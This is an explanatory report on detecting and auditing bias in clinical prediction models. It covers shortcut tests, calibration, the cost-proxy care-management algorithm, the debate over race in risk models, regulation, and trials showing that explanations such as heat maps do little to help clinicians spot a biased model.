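Brown and colleagues deal with this by including the consequences in their definition. They call the use of a characteristic a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their method, ShorT, trains many versions of a model that encode age more or less strongly:

1. Add a second final layer that predicts age from the same features as the disease.
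2. Multiply the training signal from this layer by a chosen number. A positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it discard age.
3. Train five models at each of 25 settings, 125 in all.
4. For each model, measure the average error in predicting age from its features, and how much its true and false positive rates vary with patients' age.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that models that encode age less are fairer.

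| Condition and training data | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, original | 3 years | −0.22 |
| Pleural effusion, skewed | 11 years | −0.67 |
| Pleural effusion, balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 19 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The acne data had the largest age difference, but there was no clear sign of a shortcut, so an auditor cannot infer one from the training data alone. When applied to NIH X-rays, both methods found an age shortcut for effusion.

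ShorT also shows how much accuracy, if any, is lost by reducing the reliance. Among models that detect an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. With the skewed effusion data, discarding age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced accuracy.

The two methods suit different auditors. ShorT requires the training data and enough computing power to train over a hundred models, and it assesses a training procedure rather than the model a hospital has bought. Sharma's test needs access to the network's features and retrains only a simple classifier, but it does not measure whether the model treats anyone worse.

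### Unequal error rates can come from a perfect model

ShorT measures fairness by error rates, which can differ between groups even when a model estimates every patient's risk correctly. In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) show this with two million simulated patients. The disease affects 7.1% of one group and 13.0% of the other, and the model is the exact formula that generated the data. If doctors act on risks above 10%, the model identifies 42% of the sick patients in the first group and 78% in the second. It gives a risk of 10% or less to 81% of the healthy patients in the first group and 46% in the second.

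This is because more people in the second group have risks above 10%, whether or not they turn out to be ill. A model that used age correctly could therefore look unfair by ShorT's measure, and look fairer without age, so the accuracy of the alternative models matters as well as the correlation.

Ladin and colleagues recommend comparing calibration instead. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs in that group. For example, about 20% of the members given a risk of 20% should have the outcome. This comparison can mislead if the outcome is poorly chosen or inaccurately recorded.

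### An accurate model with the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the commercial algorithm mentioned earlier, which used cost as a proxy for need. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and primary care. The industry estimated that tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year from age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race.

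The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

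The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects barriers to care, such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and mistrust.

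A simulation estimated the effect by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. They could consider for the programme any patient who scored above the 55th percentile. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

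### Why an explanation would have looked reasonable

An explanation of this algorithm would probably have reassured a reviewer. Interventional SHAP would have attributed none of the score to race, because race was not an input, and divided it among inputs such as diagnoses, medications and past costs, which are sensible predictors of future cost.

For example, suppose a model predicts next year's cost as $1,000 for each chronic condition plus half of last year's cost. Two patients each have four conditions. One patient's care cost $8,000 last year, and the other's cost $4,000 because she had trouble getting to a clinic. The model predicts $8,000 and $6,000, and SHAP correctly attributes the difference to past cost. The lower prediction may also be accurate if she still has trouble getting to a clinic next year. The explanation doesn't show that she needs as much care as the other patient.

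Splitting the gap in average scores might not have raised suspicion either, because Black patients' average was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' was at the 50th. The bias becomes visible only when the scores are compared with a measure of illness. Black patients averaged 1.9 chronic conditions and white patients 1.2.

Explanations can sometimes hint at a problem with what a model predicts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. A reviewer who saw them in a list of important inputs might suspect the model was partly predicting who gets diagnosed. But past cost would not look out of place in a model of future cost.

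Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed the cause by training three new models in the same way, each without race and each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of the top 3% who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 13.0% |
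| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this difference by 84%.

If a developer has to keep cost as the target, dropping some inputs can help. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one cost model on all 150 inputs and another on 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A developer could not have learned this from attributions, because past cost is useful for predicting cost, and would have needed a record of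 patients' later health. The sample need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes.

### Should clinical models use race?

Some medical societies and scholars want to remove race from every clinical prediction model. They argue that race is a social category that doctors record inconsistently, and that using it in medicine encourages the false belief that race is biological. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

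Estimates of kidney function are the strongest example in favour of removing race. For patients with the same blood test result, age and sex, the older equations estimated higher kidney function if the patient was Black. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. A 2021 equation leaves race out, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

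In other cases, removing race from a model hurts the group it is meant to protect. Among Americans with prediabetes, Black patients are about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes. Ladin and colleagues describe a model, built from the records of more than a million people, that underestimates Black patients' risk if it leaves out race. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, 51% of those selected would be Black with race in the model and 31% without it. The model without race would rank some white patients ahead of Black patients who were more likely to develop diabetes.

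Attributions would look similar for the old kidney equations and the diabetes model, since race changes the score in both. The two cases differ in whether the adjustment makes the estimate more accurate and in what doctors do with the result.

Removing race from a calculation can also change how a care provider is rated, even when its care stays the same. Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) reports that leaving these data out of mortality calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres appear better or worse than before.

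### What each position needs to show

Ladin and colleagues convened 14 experts, who agreed on 31 principles and recommendations. Their advice on using race depends on whether a prediction helps a patient make a choice or helps a health system ration care, and they did not endorse removing race from every model.

A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy is harmed if his estimated risk is too high or too low, so he mainly needs an accurate estimate. The panel would allow race in such a model only if it adds information that other available measurements do not, its effect is statistically robust, and including it would change some patients' decisions. A large SHAP value for race does not establish any of these, so a developer would have to build the model with and without race, compare calibration in each group, and count how many decisions change. Ladin and colleagues cite work in which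 race improved accuracy substantially but brought only modest clinical benefits, and they conclude that a model without race may often be preferable.

When a health system rations care, every patient benefits from a higher priority, whether or not the estimate is accurate. In these cases, the panel would decide whether to include race mainly by whether doing so reduces disparities. That requires comparing who would receive care under each version of the model and how ill those patients are.

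Both arguments for including race fail if the recorded outcome is biased, because race may then help the model reproduce the bias. The direction of the error matters. Doctors often miss disease in disadvantaged patients, so records probably understate Black patients' risk of diabetes. Label bias is therefore unlikely to explain why their recorded risk is higher. When the recorded outcome is cost of care, however, the error makes Black patients look healthier than they are.

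People who want to remove race also need evidence about outcomes. Ladin and colleagues point out that developers have removed race from several equations without always showing that the new versions are calibrated for each racial group. A new equation can look accurate overall but be much less accurate than the old one for a small group. If the objection is to any use of race, an auditor must also check for proxies for race.

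US rules focus partly on inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The American College of Radiology (ACR) explains that a 2024 rule requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use these characteristics as inputs. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that a court struck down only the rule's provisions on gender identity. A search for these inputs would find the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex, but would not reveal its racial bias.

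Evidence of unequal results now has less legal force under another law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. In July 2026 the US health department (HHS) stopped treating unintended disparities as violations in themselves under its Title VI rules, but it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

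## Do explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

A doctor who is shown an explanation with each prediction could in principle see that the model is relying on the wrong thing and ignore the prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw nine cases: first two without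 AI, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a biased one.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biases. Each participant saw only one of them:

- The model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.
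- It always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always gave a high probability of COPD when the X-ray had been through a particular image filter.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased pneumonia predictions came from a model trained to predict age. Its heat map highlighted bones instead of the lungs. The predictions for the other two diagnoses were ordinary. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226).

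Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their assessments (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows how their accuracy changed with each model, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the ordinary model raised it. Heat maps reduced that loss by an estimated 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have recovered almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy, had no effect, or made accuracy slightly worse. The study is good evidence that heat maps don't fully restore accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that they help somewhat.

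Without heat maps, most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, as expected, because all three biases made the model report too much disease. The study did not test a model that misses disease in one group, such as women or Black patients. Grad-CAM would probably be even less useful for such a model, because it leaves out evidence that lowers a score.

### Why the heat maps did not help

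The researchers tried to make the problem easy to spot. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease and that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model.

A doctor who notices that the pneumonia map is odd still has to see that the bright areas are bone, realise that bones indicate a patient's age, and conclude that the model is responding to age instead of infection.

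Many participants also had no reason to look for bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, people who had been warned rejected the faulty model only if they also saw concept activation results, so a warning alone may not be enough.

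Doctors may not turn to the explanation even when they suspect a mistake. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tracked where doctors looked during simulated treatment decisions and found that they gave more attention to unsafe AI recommendations than to safe ones, but no more attention to the explanations that came with the unsafe ones.

A plausible explanation can also reassure people wrongly. This probably matters little in Jabbour's study, where the biased maps were implausible, but many real shortcuts lie in the same organ as the disease. There is some evidence of this effect from a different kind of support, the citations that a language model gives for its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a model's advice. When they had been right and the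 model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no citation supported the advice, but only 35% of the time if one did. (The advice with and without support concerned different questions, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.)

### Would real clinics or better-trained readers do better?

Unlike participants in an online survey, a hospital doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a wrong prediction. But hospital doctors are also short of time. According to an editorial published with the study and quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, time pressure would probably make over-reliance on AI worse.

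The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were not specialists in reading X-rays. Specialists might get more from a heat map, but the evidence for this is weak. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

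Experience also gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. These figures measure the effect of the advice itself.

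Jabbour's study also tested only one style of explanation, so later experiments with other styles are more informative on that point.

### Other kinds of explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of displaying a model's output. All four showed the model's prediction and its confidence. One showed nothing else, while the others added a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

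| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when to follow it. Grad-CAM differed little from no explanation in both columns.

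In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors tried to name the skin disease in a photograph, which was a harder task. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to medical expertise, but the doctors' accuracy could not fall much, because their first diagnosis, made without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did in the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

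Both experiments used models trained to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so neither tested a biased model. With AI assistance, the gap in the public's accuracy between skin tones narrowed from 3.3 to 1.7 points. The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which a tool that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among primary care doctors. The model's accuracy may therefore matter more for fairness than its explanation.

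The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. When primary care doctors saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points among those given written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This might also limit the harm from a biased model, since a doctor who has already diagnosed heart failure has a reason to question a prediction of pneumonia.

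Explanations based on examples have had mixed results. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans, cut it to 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, yet average confidence rose slightly.

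Studies of counterfactuals and SHAP often measure whether people like or understand the explanation. The same imaging review describes an experiment where 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactual images more than LIME maps. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians preferred SHAP to counterfactuals and to anchors, which are short rules that are enough to determine a prediction. But trust is helpful only if the model is trustworthy, and a clinician can prefer an explanation without being able to spot a proxy in it.

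*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of a wider set of experiments, is somewhat more favourable. In these experiments, explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. However, they sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong. A doctor might therefore recognise a generally poor model with the help of explanations, but miss one that is accurate for most patients and biased against a few.

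### What regulators and guidelines ask for

US policy relies partly on clinicians to check a model's reasoning. The University of Michigan reports that guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but this exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Jabbour's results give reason to doubt that these reviews would catch bias.

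The EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Developers must also design them so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. To address discrimination, the Act separately requires developers to examine their data for possible biases. Under the Act, explanations therefore support human oversight but do not replace checking the data.

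Two guidelines cover research on prediction models. TRIPOD+AI lists what a study should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge the risk of bias, which includes flaws in how a study was done. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, say that neither focuses on how to produce and check explanations, although TRIPOD+AI has an item on fairness. They propose three additional checks for developers:

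1. Check that the explanations make clinical sense, both for individual patients and for the model as a whole.
2. Repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, or with different random starting points, and see whether the most important inputs stay the same.
3. Check that there is a plausible biological or clinical reason for each influential input.

These checks could catch unstable explanations and odd predictors, but a biased model could pass all three. The care-management algorithm probably would have passed, because its inputs looked sensible and their importance would probably have been stable across samples.

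The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, gives more weight to performance than to explanations. It says developers should report results for clinically relevant subgroups, look for gaps and say where predictions are less reliable. It accepts that SHAP can help show which inputs mattered, but notes that explanations also have problems.

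### One patient or many

Doctors see one patient at a time, and bias is hard to recognise in a single case. Suppose 40% of patients aged 80 or over who have respiratory failure have pneumonia, and a model predicts pneumonia for all of them. Each prediction has a 40% chance of being right, so a doctor who sees only one has little reason to suspect the model.

An auditor can look at ten of these patients together. If the patients are unrelated, the chance that all ten have pneumonia is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 10,000, so ten predictions of pneumonia would be a strong sign that something is wrong. The auditor can also compare patients aged 79 and 80, who should be medically similar, and see the predictions jump. Heat maps become more useful once the auditor suspects age, because the auditor can then check whether they highlight bone in patient after patient.

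Nicolson and colleagues also distinguish explanations used to find faults during development from those used in clinical decisions, and they study only the second. The disappointing results from bedside trials therefore don't show that explanations are useless to developers. *MEDebiaser* (2025) describes a tool that lets physicians take part in development. They look through a model's attention maps for a set of images, pick out those where the model seems to be using the wrong area, and mark the correct one. In a test with ear endoscopy images, each team used the tool to reduce a model's bias on one label.

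The same explanation can serve both purposes, as an example in Zhang and colleagues shows. Researchers built a model to predict infection with the bacterium *E. coli* from the records of 52,554 intensive-care patients, and SHAP ranked gender and age among the most influential inputs. Women get more urinary infections, so there may be a good medical reason to use gender. After seeing the ranking, a developer can compare the model's errors in women and men, and Zhang and colleagues list this kind of analysis among the improvements the study needs. The researchers also put the SHAP values into an online tool for doctors, but a doctor sees the values for only one patient and cannot make that comparison.
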